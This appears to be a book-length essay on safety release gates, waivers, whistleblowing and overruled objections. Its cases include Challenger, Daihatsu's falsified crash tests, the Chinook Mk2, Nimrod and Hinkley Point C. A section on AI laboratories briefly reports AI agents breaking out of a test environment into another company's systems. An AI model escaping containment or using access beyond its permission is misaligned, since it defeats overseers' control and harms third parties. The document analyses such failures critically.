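A harder problem for Vaughan's theory is that engineers are often right to relax a limit. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, and most never destroyed anything. After a disaster, ordinary learning that went wrong once can look like drift. One reasonable way to distinguish the two is to look at how the organisation responded when a prediction failed. Thiokol had said that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. An organisation that was learning would have stopped flying when it measured 0.171 inches, at least until it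 understood why the prediction was wrong.

### The AI laboratories

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the companies building frontier AI are drifting in the same way. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX crashes: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They say all four are visible in AI laboratories today.

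The evidence is thinnest for production pressure. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to NASA's. They support this with a 2014 book, a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, a 2018 paper on race rhetoric and a 2025 paper on cooperation between laboratories. Three of these are older than the current industry, and none documents an actual release decision. The claim may be true, but the paper has no testimony comparable to Lund's.

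For false assurance, they cite research on the weaknesses of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, and OpenAI's August 2026 report on agents that broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The report is solid evidence that containment failed, but it would support the theory better if it also showed that OpenAI had relaxed its precautions because earlier tests went well. The general worry is still reasonable, and the arithmetic strengthens it. The 11.7% bound relies on the assumption that the same machine flew 24 times, whereas a new AI model can differ in important ways from the last one, so the safe use of older models may be weak evidence that the new one is safe.

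Several safety researchers have left the laboratories and said publicly that products came before safety, which is some first-hand evidence of structural secrecy. Their accounts are serious, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. The paper also claims that the findings of "red teams", who attack a model to expose its faults, may lack the authority to change a decision, and cites two 2022 studies of red-teaming methods in support.

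Independent oversight is the best documented. AI companies publish the frameworks under which they test their own models and decide whether to release them, so anyone can see that they largely check themselves. But "erosion" seems the wrong word, because AI developers started without a regulator comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration, which had powers over Boeing and handed them back to the company. Legislators have also been adding duties for AI developers since 2025.

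The mapping is mostly analogy, though documents support parts of it. Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly conceptual and acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence and that "consistency is not proof". The resignations and revised safety policies would look much the same if the companies were learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues also concede that faults in AI are harder to measure than a burnt ring, and that people in the field are more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were.

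They propose a test in which researchers would collect every version of the companies' safety policies and code whether each change made the policy stricter or looser. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety findings. If they are drifting, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the wording should become more permissive over time.

The test is a good idea, but its results will be hard to interpret, because a rival's new model brings competitive pressure and new safety findings on the same day. It also covers only what companies publish. NASA's published rule remained "fail-safe" throughout, and the change appeared in waivers, briefing charts and tracking records that outsiders saw only after a presidential commission demanded them.

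## Schedule pressure and overruled objections

Normalisation can explain why the people in charge see no danger, but often somebody else sees it. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger and were overruled. In such cases, the decision depends partly on what happens to the objection and how much a delay would cost.

*Production pressure* is the influence of schedule, cost and competition on decisions about safety. A tester is under it when a launch date leaves no time to repeat a failed test, even if nobody has ordered them to cut corners and every manager wants an honest result. Officers in an air force that is short of helicopters are under it too, although they have no profit motive.

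An objection can fail in three ways: the person who has it keeps quiet, a manager hears it but doesn't pass it on, or the person responsible for the release hears it and goes ahead anyway. Companies often respond to a scandal by setting up a hotline, but that doesn't help when senior people have already heard the objection and rejected it.

### Silence and retaliation

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term "organisational silence" in 2000 for the widespread withholding of concerns within an organisation. In a 2003 study with Patricia Hewlin, they interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them. Many also thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. Forty interviews are too few to give a reliable rate for workers in general,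 but the reasons are plausible.

The fear has some basis. "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, left under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified described threats or reprisals. The lower figure is probably closer to the ordinary risk, because the fraud study covers only cases big enough to become public. Legislators try to reduce this risk with whistleblower clauses, including some in recent AI laws.

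Employees at Mitsubishi Motors raised objections that went no further. Fortune (2016) reported on an investigation into the company's false fuel-economy figures, which were not a safety matter. In 2005 managers brushed off a new employee who said that the testing division was making up numbers. In a 2011 compliance survey, some employees mentioned other falsifications, but nobody passed their answers on to more senior managers.

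### Daihatsu's safety tests

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, makes small cars. To get a model approved in Japan, it has to show in tests that the car meets safety and environmental standards. An official inspector watches some of these tests, and the company runs others itself and sends in the results.

In April 2023, after someone had reported the company to an outside body, Daihatsu admitted that staff had rigged side-impact tests on cars for overseas markets. They had cut notches into the back of the plastic door lining on the test cars, but not on the cars sold to customers, so that the lining would break without leaving sharp edges.

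Daihatsu appointed a former transport ministry official and two outside lawyers, one of them a former judge, to a committee to investigate. In December 2023 the committee's summary report, *調査報告書（概要版）* (Kaiami, Nishina and Nakayama, 2023), reported 174 further irregularities. The oldest dated from 1989, and the number rose from 2014. Staff had submitted test results containing false information in 143 cases, tampered with the car or the equipment in 28, and manipulated the underlying data in three. Including the cases already public, the irregularities affected 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023).

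The committee mainly blames the development schedule. Daihatsu's executives believed that fast development set the company apart from its competitors. Planners assumed that every stage would go well and left no spare time for problems. Styling decisions tended to run late and engineers sometimes had to change the design, so delays accumulated at certification, the last stage. A crash test destroys the car, and the company limited the number of test cars to save money, so staff faced what the committee describes as a one-shot contest. Colleagues in other departments assumed the car would pass and considered it unthinkable to change the sales date.

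This was bad planning even for a company whose cars are good. Suppose that a new model must pass 20 tests, that it has a 95% chance of passing each at the first attempt, and that the results are independent. The chance of passing all 20 is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

so nearly two models in three would need at least one repeat. Even with a 98% chance on each test, one model in three would. The figures are only illustrative, but a plan without repeats needs very high pass rates to work honestly.

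In some cases the schedule made an honest test impossible. In a side-impact test in September 2014, the car's own electronics should have detected the collision and fired the airbags. Daihatsu had not yet developed those electronics, so staff fired the airbags with a timer and submitted the results. The committee concluded that staff who did this knew the rule, weighed it against the schedule and told themselves that the car was safe anyway.

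Schedule pressure doesn't explain every case. In tests of how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, the impact was faster than the rules allowed, which made the tests harder to pass. The car passed, and the authorities might well have accepted the result, but staff recorded a lower speed to avoid having to explain it. In 1998, well before the post-2014 increase that the committee links to fast development, a tester gave an inspector data prepared from a rehearsal instead of the real measurement. That increase may also partly reflect better records.

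Few people seem to have told senior managers. The committee found no evidence that managers had ordered or tolerated the cheating, except in a very few cases involving the head of an office. Managers knew little about certification, and staff expected no help from them. Employees used the company's internal reporting system 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023. Some raised underlying problems, but the committee found no report that pointed to the cheating itself. In 2022 the staff who ran the system sent about 60% of the cases they investigated back to the department where the problem had arisen. They also did not tell anonymous callers the outcome.

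The company's leaders did receive one relevant warning. After errors in several applications in 2019 and 2020, two departments told them at a meeting that certification cars needed to match production cars, and that building every design change into the certification cars would take longer. The company decided to include only the changes that affected performance, and added two weeks to the schedule. Nobody at the meeting reported cheating, but the leaders learned that proper certification needed more time than they allowed.

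Kaiami and colleagues say the employees were victims of management and cannot be strongly condemned. This seems fair to those who had to test airbags without a controller, but too generous to those who changed a speed to avoid a conversation.

Daihatsu staff faked many test results for cars that would probably have passed. Japan's transport ministry, in *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), listed 142 irregularities in applications for approval in Japan. Daihatsu's own checks found that only one of them might have hidden a failure to meet the standards. It was a possible problem with doors unlocking after a side collision, and Toyota knew of no accidents connected with it.

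They still broke the law. In *自動車の型式指定申請に係る違反の是正命令* (2024), an order to correct the violations, the ministry cited rules against presenting an altered test car and putting false statements in an application. The law required honest evidence regardless of how the car would have performed in a crash.

### The release of the Chinook Mk2

In the early 1990s the Royal Air Force (RAF) sent its Chinook transport helicopters back to Boeing to be upgraded to the Mk2 standard, which included a computer system to control the engines. The Ministry of Defence's test establishment at Boscombe Down assessed the Mk2 but could only advise on it. A ministry official, the Controller Aircraft, decided whether to release it to the military, and a senior RAF officer then authorised squadrons to fly it.

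Boscombe Down, the testing establishment, would not recommend releasing the Chinook Mk2. In a memo of 30 September 1993, published in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010), it called a flaw in the engine computer "positively dangerous". According to *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), an independent review for the government, the testers could not verify the software or adequately measure its unpredictable behaviour. They called this an "unquantifiable risk".

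Sir Donald Spiers, the Controller Aircraft, issued an interim release on 9 November 1993 and made Boscombe Down's recommended precautions mandatory. Crews had to do extra checks before flight, keep the helicopter's weight below 18 tonnes, and land as soon as possible if an engine behaved strangely. Spiers, who worked for the ministry's procurement branch, rejected Boscombe Down's advice on whether to release the helicopter but followed its advice on reducing the risk, so Computer Weekly's claim that the RAF ignored Boscombe Down is too strong. But the precautions could not verify the software, and the ministry gave the Mk2 a full release only in September 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the software.

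Production pressure was high. Philip and colleagues call the changeover "fraught and to some degree chaotic". Upgraded helicopters came back late, and the RAF had to keep Chinooks flying while it was still getting to know the new version. Campaign4Change, a campaigning journalist's website, quotes a draft memo from June 1994 in which a senior RAF officer complained that Boscombe Down's attitude did "nothing to engender aircrew confidence in the aircraft". His complaint may have been accurate, but it has no bearing on whether the software was safe.

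By then one of the helicopters, Chinook ZD576, had crashed. On 2 June 1994, two days after arriving at its base, it flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in western Scotland, killing its four crew and 25 passengers from Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community.

No inquiry has established that the engine software caused the crash. The engineering investigator concluded that both engines were working normally at the time, and found no malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly in a radar altimeter. He could not confirm that the helicopter had been fully serviceable, because fire had damaged most of the wreckage and the helicopter had no voice or data recorder. A false engine warning, which Boscombe Down had said was possible, might have distracted the pilots without leaving a trace, but nobody has evidence that this happened.

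Two senior RAF officers found the pilots grossly negligent, although RAF rules allowed that finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The government set the finding aside in 2011, as the review recommended. There is too little evidence to blame either the pilots or the software.

One can criticise the release without knowing what caused the crash. In 2000 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the ministry's acceptance of the Mk2 into service was flawed. Philip and colleagues were milder, writing that the problems were well known and the ministry was dealing with them.

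The dispute continues. When Liam Fox, then defence secretary, presented the review to Parliament in July 2011, he said that anyone alleging a cover-up of technical faults would "find no support here", according to Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011). He also noted the Chinook's excellent safety record since the crash. West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary* reports that he called for a new review in June 2026 because he now believed the ministry might have misled him about the helicopter's airworthiness.

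The bereaved families' group, the Chinook Justice Campaign, argues that internal memos prove the helicopter was not airworthy. Some of its evidence needs careful reading. *Andy Burnham supported us before becoming PM* (2026), a petition update by the group, attributes the phrase "not to be relied upon in any way whatsoever" to the ministry's test pilots and engineers, but the group's website gives the same phrase as the meaning of "interim". According to the review, however, a limited first release was common and let squadrons fly within set restrictions.

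The families asked the High Court to review the government's refusal to hold a new inquiry. In July 2026 a judge refused permission without ruling on their evidence, because they had applied too late, according to West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on*. They now plan to go to the European Court of Human Rights. The judgment may still help them because, according to West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’*, it records that Boscombe Down sent a message on 2 June 1994, the date of the accident, warning strongly against flying the Mk2. Philip and colleagues describe pauses in Boscombe Down's test flying as not unusual, and say that squadrons could carry on within the existing limits, but such a strong warning doesn't sound like part of a routine pause.

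The ministry opposes a new inquiry. The government maintains that the crash was "a tragic accident" and that six earlier inquiries are enough, according to MyFinanceReporter's *Chinook Justice Campaign Escalates Fight for Public Inquiry After 30 Years* (2025). Even so, by July 2026 officials had recalled about 280 files from the archive and were still looking into the helicopter's airworthiness. In late October the families were still waiting for answers.

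Spiers's decision to allow the release was probably closer to a waiver than to a knowing breach in the strict sense, because the ministry approved its own aircraft and its procedures allowed an early release with restrictions. This judgement would change if the files showed that the ministry's rules required verified software before any release.

### Forged evidence and rejected evidence

At Daihatsu, the people who ran the tests forged the results, so the officials approving the cars had no way of knowing that there was anything to object to. A more honest test team with more time and more cars might have prevented most of the trouble. In the Chinook case, the ministry already had an honest test team at Boscombe Down, which reported its doubts, and the official who released the helicopter knew about them.

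An honest objection is also much easier to discover afterwards than a falsified test. Some of Daihatsu's cheating stayed hidden for decades because a false test report looks like a true one. Boscombe Down's engineers put their objections in writing, so people can still argue about them more than 30 years later.

The two cases also differ in what the decision-makers can be blamed for. Most of Daihatsu's executives seem not to have known about the forgeries, and the criticism of them is that they set a schedule that encouraged cheating and never checked for it. Spiers knew what the testers thought and had the authority to decide as he did. Whether he was right depends on how much weight he should have given their objection.

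### Which objections should stop a release

In any large project, some engineer always objects, so if every objection stopped a release, nothing complicated would ever enter service. People also remember the objections that came before disasters and forget the rest. Without the Chinook crash, for example, few people would have heard of the memo of September 1993.

Bayes' rule helps here. Let $D$ mean that a system is dangerous and $O$ that someone objects. Then

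$$P(D \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(O \mid D)\,P(D) + P(O \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}.$$

Suppose that 5% of proposed releases are dangerous, and that at least one engineer objects to 90% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the safe ones. An objection then raises the chance of danger to only about 11%. If a test establishment formally refuses to recommend 60% of the dangerous releases but only 3% of the safe ones, its refusal raises the chance to about 51%, even though it misses more of the dangerous releases. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the objector's record matters. A manager who says that the testers always object should be able to say how often their objections turned out to be wrong.

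Even 11% may be far too high for a passenger helicopter, so a lone engineer's objection can justify a delay if a failure would kill people.

The content of an objection also matters. A manager can weigh an engineer's prediction that a system will fail against other judgements. But when an engineer points out that nobody has done a required test, that is a fact about the evidence, and the manager can answer it only with the test result or a waiver from someone entitled to grant one. Believing that the system will probably work does not answer the objection, nor does complaining about morale or the launch date. Daihatsu's staff were probably right that most of their cars would pass, but they still had no right to submit the results.

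An objection should therefore stop a release if it comes from someone with the expertise and access to know, and if it identifies a mandated requirement that the system fails or that nobody has shown it to meet. The release should stay stopped until someone answers the substance of the objection. It helps if the objector can say what evidence would change their mind, because otherwise the objection might block the system forever.

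Boscombe Down's objection meets most of this standard. It came from the ministry's own experts and concerned software that Boeing's hazard analysis had classed as safety-critical. The main doubt is whether verification was a binding condition of release. Spiers's restrictions partly addressed the objection, because they included instructions for crews on what to do if the engines malfunctioned. Grounding the Mk2 would also have carried risks, since the RAF had been moving most troops in Northern Ireland by helicopter after a terrorist attack on an Army bus. Those risks could justify using a helicopter with unverified software to keep soldiers off dangerous roads, but they are a weaker reason for using one to take 25 people to a conference near Inverness, especially as the base still had one of the older Chinooks.

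## The parts of a release gate

An objection can stop a release only if someone has to answer it before the release goes ahead. NASA had four levels of review before each shuttle launch and Challenger passed all of them, so having a gate is not enough. A good gate has seven parts, and the cases so far show what goes wrong without them.

| Part | Failure it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | People move the limit after seeing the result | NASA and Thiokol came to accept seal erosion that the original design had ruled out |
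| Required evidence | A system passes on a missing or rigged test | Daihatsu staff fired airbags with a timer |
| A named decision-maker | Everyone agrees and nobody acts | General Motors' committees discussed the ignition switch for years |
| A default of "no" when evidence is missing | Objectors have to prove that the system is dangerous | Thiokol's engineers had to show that Challenger wasn't ready |
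| A route for exceptions | People hide a defect because reporting it stops all work | AGAIR had no usable list of permitted defects, and left faults out of its maintenance releases |
| A record | A known problem drops out of sight | Challenger's launch constraint disappeared from the records |
| Conditions that reopen the decision | An approval outlasts the evidence for it | Shuttles kept flying after erosion reached nearly twice the predicted maximum |

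### A hold point at Hinkley Point C

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) approves a nuclear power station in stages. When it licensed the Sizewell C site, ONR (2024) explained that the licence did not allow nuclear construction to begin and that the company would need permission for each key stage. Builders also set their own *hold points*, which they may not pass until they have met certain conditions.

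ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) describes one of these at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. The builder, NNB GenCo, wanted to install a reactor pressure vessel, the steel container that will hold the nuclear fuel. It is about 13 metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes. Nobody can show that the consequences of the vessel failing would be tolerable, so the safety argument depends on very strong evidence that it won't fail.

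NNB GenCo's hold point panel considered the list of conditions in April 2023, 15 months before it met to look at the evidence. At that stage nobody could know which conditions would be awkward to meet. The final list had 26 expectations. One concern was that a Japanese steelmaker had kept irregular manufacturing records for some nuclear forgings, and NNB GenCo had to show that this did not affect the vessel.

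The panel reviewed the evidence at two meetings in July and August 2024. NNB GenCo's internal nuclear regulator, a group of its own staff who check the project, added three more actions. When the company applied for ONR's consent that October, 12 items were still open. It could not start moving the vessel until the panel's chair, the head of internal regulation and the hold point's manager had all signed to confirm that these were closed. ONR planned to issue its consent only about a week before the move, and NNB GenCo promised to report each closure.

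ONR let NNB GenCo settle some questions later. Six of the 20 open points that the company had listed when the vessel left its French factory in 2022 were still unresolved. ONR accepted this because the company would finish the work before its first hot test of the plant. ONR also let the company postpone 15 of 64 findings from the design assessment, because they concerned work that came after installation.

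Postponing a condition is reasonable if the next gate still comes before anyone is exposed to the danger. But postponed conditions can also get lost. The people deciding at each gate can pass the difficult ones to the next, until they all reach the last gate, where a delay is most expensive.

### NASA's certificate and the British release to service

NASA pays private companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022), the company first declares that its spacecraft is ready, and NASA then checks the evidence. Each NASA office keeps a list of its tasks in a database, linked to proof that someone did them. At the *flight readiness review*, the chair asks every board member for a recommendation, and members are also expected to comment on issues outside their own field. They then sign a certificate,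 which NASA does not grant if the spacecraft fails the agency's requirements.

Signatures make it harder to agree to something without taking responsibility for it, as people did with the "GM nod". NASA also keeps an audio recording of the meeting and minutes detailed enough to show the reasons for the decision.

Anyone in the programme can lodge a formal dissent and take it as far as NASA's Administrator. The chair and someone from the dissenter's organisation then jointly present the agreed facts and both positions. If the chair decides to go ahead, NASA records the dissent alongside the specific statement in dispute. Arnold Aldrich never heard about the concern over Challenger's seals, and a procedure like this might have brought it to him. But Roger Boisjoly worked for a contractor, and the right to dissent belongs to people within NASA's programme.

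The plan also lets an office that cannot meet one of its criteria decide for itself whether the unfinished work needs a formal exception. Under schedule pressure, the office has a reason to decide that no exception is needed.

British military crews fly under a *release to service*, a document that sets out which versions of an aircraft they may fly and within what limits. The Chinook Mk2 went through an earlier form of this procedure. Issue 8 of *RA 1300*, the military rule on releases until a new issue replaced it in November 2025, separates the person who makes the case for the aircraft from the person who approves it. The official responsible for the design's airworthiness writes a recommendation, with evidence. A release authority then approves it on behalf of a *duty holder*, a senior officer who is personally accountable for the risk to life. Before issuing the release, the release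 authority must also make sure, under *RA 1021*, that the duty holder in charge of operations has heard about the known risks to life, which would make it hard for that officer to deny knowing about them later.

The release authority reviews each release at least every five years and amends it when changes in the aircraft or its use affect the limits. Crews must also be able to check the limits with their instruments or through standard procedures. A limit on cabin altitude, for example, is of little use to a crew with no gauge for it.

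### Safety cases and the Nimrod

The evidence for an aircraft or a reactor can fill thousands of pages, so the person deciding whether to release it needs to know what the evidence shows. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers list the hazards in a hazard log and explain how each one could cause an accident, what prevents that, how they know the prevention works and how much risk remains. The British Ministry of Defence advises in *SMP11. Hazard Log* that staff should never delete a hazard but mark it as closed, so that later readers can see that someone once considered it.

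The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

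British military regulations had required safety cases since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hot duct hazard was in both groups, so the two percentages can't be added together.

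Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

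Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, for much the same reason that the shuttle's 24 safe flights were. British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF began using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. So the first 20 years provided little evidence about the danger of refuelling in the air.

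Above all, the Nimrod's release gate lacked a default rule that an open hazard stops the sign-off. People treated open hazards as leftover work. Someone who knew nothing about fuel systems could have spotted the problem by counting the entries marked "Open". Nobody reopened the decision either, even after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have been a "wake up call".

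On his account, people at BAE knew that the safety case was unfinished, but he did not accuse them of knowing that the aircraft was likely to catch fire. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, noted that the review was not a public inquiry with statutory powers, though he did not doubt its independence.

### What makes a waiver sound

Organisations that knowingly release a system that does not meet its requirements often have a document that seems to permit it. NASA waived its fail-safe rule for the shuttle's booster joints, and Boeing recorded its decision to postpone repairing an alert on the 737 MAX. The process for granting exceptions therefore needs at least as much care as the rest of the gate.

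Anyone asked to sign a waiver should first find out who made the requirement, because a company can waive its own rules but not the law. NASA's flight readiness plan explicitly does not override any law or regulation unless someone has obtained a specific exemption. If a system fails a legal requirement, a waiver signed by the company's own vice president leaves that requirement in force and only shows that the vice president knew about the failure. The company still has to meet the requirement, get an exemption from the authority that can grant one, or not release the system.

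Where a waiver is possible, the next question is whether the system is known to be worse than the standard or whether nobody has proved that it meets it. *RA 1300* has a separate procedure for each:

- A *clearance with limited evidence* is for an aircraft that probably meets its safety target but lacks full proof. Officials must review it at least once a year, and it should last no more than five years.
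- An *operational emergency clearance* is for flying at a higher risk than the target allows. It covers a particular activity for a set period. Crews can use it only in the face of enemy action or another threat to life, in training for these, or to evaluate options for contingency plans.

A system that lacks proof of safety should be tested, but releasing one with a known extra danger requires a very good reason. If the same form covers both cases, people can easily describe a known danger as a gap in the paperwork.

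A waiver also needs an expiry date soon enough to have an effect, because otherwise it becomes the new standard without anyone noticing. The Chinook Mk2 flew under its interim release for about four years and ten months, which would have just fitted within the five-year limit. The rule's yearly reviews are therefore probably more useful than the limit.

The waiver should name the person who signs it, and that person should be senior enough for the size of the gap. If an entire aircraft is to fly on limited evidence, the Secretary of State for Defence has to authorise it. NASA sends exceptions to the next level of review. Escalating the decision takes it away from the people with the most immediate interest in meeting the deadline.

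The waiver should also state what will reduce the risk in the meantime, and someone has to check that this measure is sufficient. AGAIR's crews relied on a 29-minute oxygen supply for flights that needed about 90 minutes. Anyone filling in a form that required both numbers would have seen the shortfall.

There should be a limit on renewals. NASA's exceptions now apply to a single mission, which sounds strict, but Lawrence Mulloy's six waivers also covered one flight each. If a waiver accepts a 1% chance of disaster on each flight, the chance of at least one disaster in six flights is

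$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^6 \approx 5.9\%.$$

Someone who would sign for a 1% risk might refuse to sign for a 6% risk, but when each waiver covers only one flight, nobody has to consider the total. One solution is to send every second renewal to a more senior person, with the running total on the form, and to stop the system after a fixed number of renewals.

Finally, the organisation should tell the regulator when it waives a rule, even one of its own. People inside a company can get used to a waiver that a regulator may find startling. The regulator might also realise that the company had no power to grant the waiver, as was the case when Boeing deferred the alert repair.

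### Nine tests out of ten

Suppose a company plans to open a driverless shuttle bus service on Monday. By Saturday the bus has passed nine of its ten required tests. In the tenth, it had to brake from 30 km/h to a stop within 12 metres on a wet road in all ten runs, but it did so in only eight.

It is normal for a gate to cause trouble shortly before release. NASA's policy for launch services puts the flight readiness review about three days before launch, when arrangements have already been made.

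The criterion settles the first argument, which is whether the bus came close enough to passing. Months ago, before anyone knew the result, the company wrote that the bus must make ten stops out of ten, so eight is a failure. Passing 90% of all its tests does not change that, because good steering does not compensate for bad brakes.

Somebody else will suggest running the test again. If the bus really stops in time on 80% of attempts, the chance of ten good stops in a row is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If the team repeats the whole test up to six times over the weekend, the chance of at least one perfect set is

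$$1 - (1 - 0.8^{10})^6 \approx 49\%.$$

The team would have an almost even chance of passing without repairing anything. The rules on evidence should therefore count every attempt and allow another only after someone has found and corrected a cause of the failure. If engineers make the bus brake harder, they also have to retest whether standing passengers fall over.

The company has named its operations director to decide whether the service opens on Monday. One test has failed, so the service will not open unless the people who want to open it persuade her. To keep it closed, she does not have to show that the bus will hit someone.

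They can ask for an exception. If the braking distance is in the company's operating permit, she has no power to grant one, and only the transport authority can help. Its office may be closed until Monday, in which case the launch has to wait. If the distance is only the company's own target, she could sign a waiver that lets the bus run on dry roads at up to 15 km/h. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter, but the team would still have to test the bus at the lower speed. The waiver could expire after two weeks, be renewable once and be sent to the transport authority the day she signs it.

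The record should show eight stops out of ten, her reasons, and the name of anyone who disagreed. A later reader would learn almost nothing from "Passed with conditions", even though it would be true. She also writes down what would reopen the decision, such as any stop longer than the limit, a change to the braking software, or rain, so that if it rains on Tuesday, the buses go back to the depot without another meeting.

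Who this director should be, and who should be able to overrule her, is a harder question than any of these.

### Paperwork and delay

Critics of gates complain that they turn into paperwork. Their best example is the Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave's findings support much of their case. He found that military safety cases were often enormous, hard to understand and written by outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. He called the result "paper safety" and thought it had become dangerous because it reassured people. Lord Cullen had made similar criticisms of railway safety cases after the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

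Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He wanted the services to write them in-house, keep them short, give maintainers and crews a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The ministry's current manual, *MASSC*, has a chapter on these traps. The advice is sensible, but it comes from particular failures and does not prove that shorter documents prevent accidents.

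A good way to tell whether a gate is just paperwork is to check whether it ever changes anything. At Hinkley Point, the internal regulator added three actions, and the vessel could not move while 12 items remained open. With the Nimrod, hazards marked "Open" did not delay anything. If a gate has never delayed a release, either the organisation's work is remarkably good or the reviewers are not checking it.

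The other complaint is that gates cost lives by delaying useful systems. This can be true. Suppose that a system saves $s$ lives a week, that a required test takes $w$ weeks, and that there is a chance $p$ of a fault that would kill $H$ people and that the test would catch. Waiting saves lives on average only if

$$pH > sw.$$

If a system would save one life a week, delaying its release by two weeks leads to two deaths. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that would kill 100 people, waiting saves five lives on average and is worth it. If the chance is 1%, waiting saves only one life on average and does more harm than good.

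The military's emergency clearance exists for such situations, so a gate can account for what is lost by waiting. If the requirement is legal, the company can take the same calculation to the regulator and ask for an exemption. It cannot reasonably decide alone and release the system without telling anyone. The value of $p$ is hardest to know when the test is missing, and a company about to earn money from the release is badly placed to guess it.

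This reply does not fully remove the problem, because the official at the gate still has a personal reason to be too cautious. Everyone can name the person who approved a system that crashed, while the people who die because a system came late are usually impossible to identify. An organisation can partly correct for this by having the official record the expected harm from each delay alongside the reasons for it, and by checking later whether anyone found a problem during the delay.

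## Who decides at the gate and how independent they are

The bus company's operations director can keep the service closed on Monday, but she would need a lot of courage to do so if the chief executive could dismiss her and her bonus depended on opening on time. She might also never learn that the service should stay closed if she heard about the brake tests only from the launch team.

A reviewer's independence depends on at least five things. Their *reporting line* determines who can promote, move or dismiss them. Their *budget* pays for staff and tests, so whoever controls it can leave them unable to check anything. Their *pay* is their personal income, including bonuses and any future contracts they hope to get. Their *information* is what they can find out without the goodwill of the people they are checking. They have the *power to stop* a release if it can't go ahead over their objection,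 or at least if someone senior has to overrule them openly.

Organisations usually choose between four arrangements, or combine them. The table gives the typical position for each.

| | Internal safety staff | Separate technical authority inside the organisation | Paid outside auditor | State regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Often the managers who want the release | The head of the organisation | Its own partners, though the client can replace it | The government |
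| Budget | The project's or the company's | Central funds | The client's fee | Public money or fees set by law |
| Pay | From the company, sometimes with bonuses for meeting deadlines | From the organisation, with no link to the schedule | Depends on repeat business | A public salary, perhaps with hopes of a job in industry |
| Information | Very good | Good | What the client shows it | What it can legally demand and has the staff to understand |
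| Power to stop | Whatever the company allows | Over technical rules and waivers | None, unless the law requires its approval | Legal |

Internal staff know the most but are the easiest to pressure, while a regulator generally knows less and is harder to pressure. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tries to get the advantages of both by letting manufacturers' employees make some of its decisions. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of this arrangement failing.

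### How MCAS grew

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and placed them differently, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. The flight-control software MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. In both MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

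Boeing first meant MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots almost never fly. It could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees at a time, and it checked how hard the aircraft was turning before it acted. After test flights showed that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The turning check was no use at low speed, so Boeing dropped it there, which left the software dependent on one sensor.

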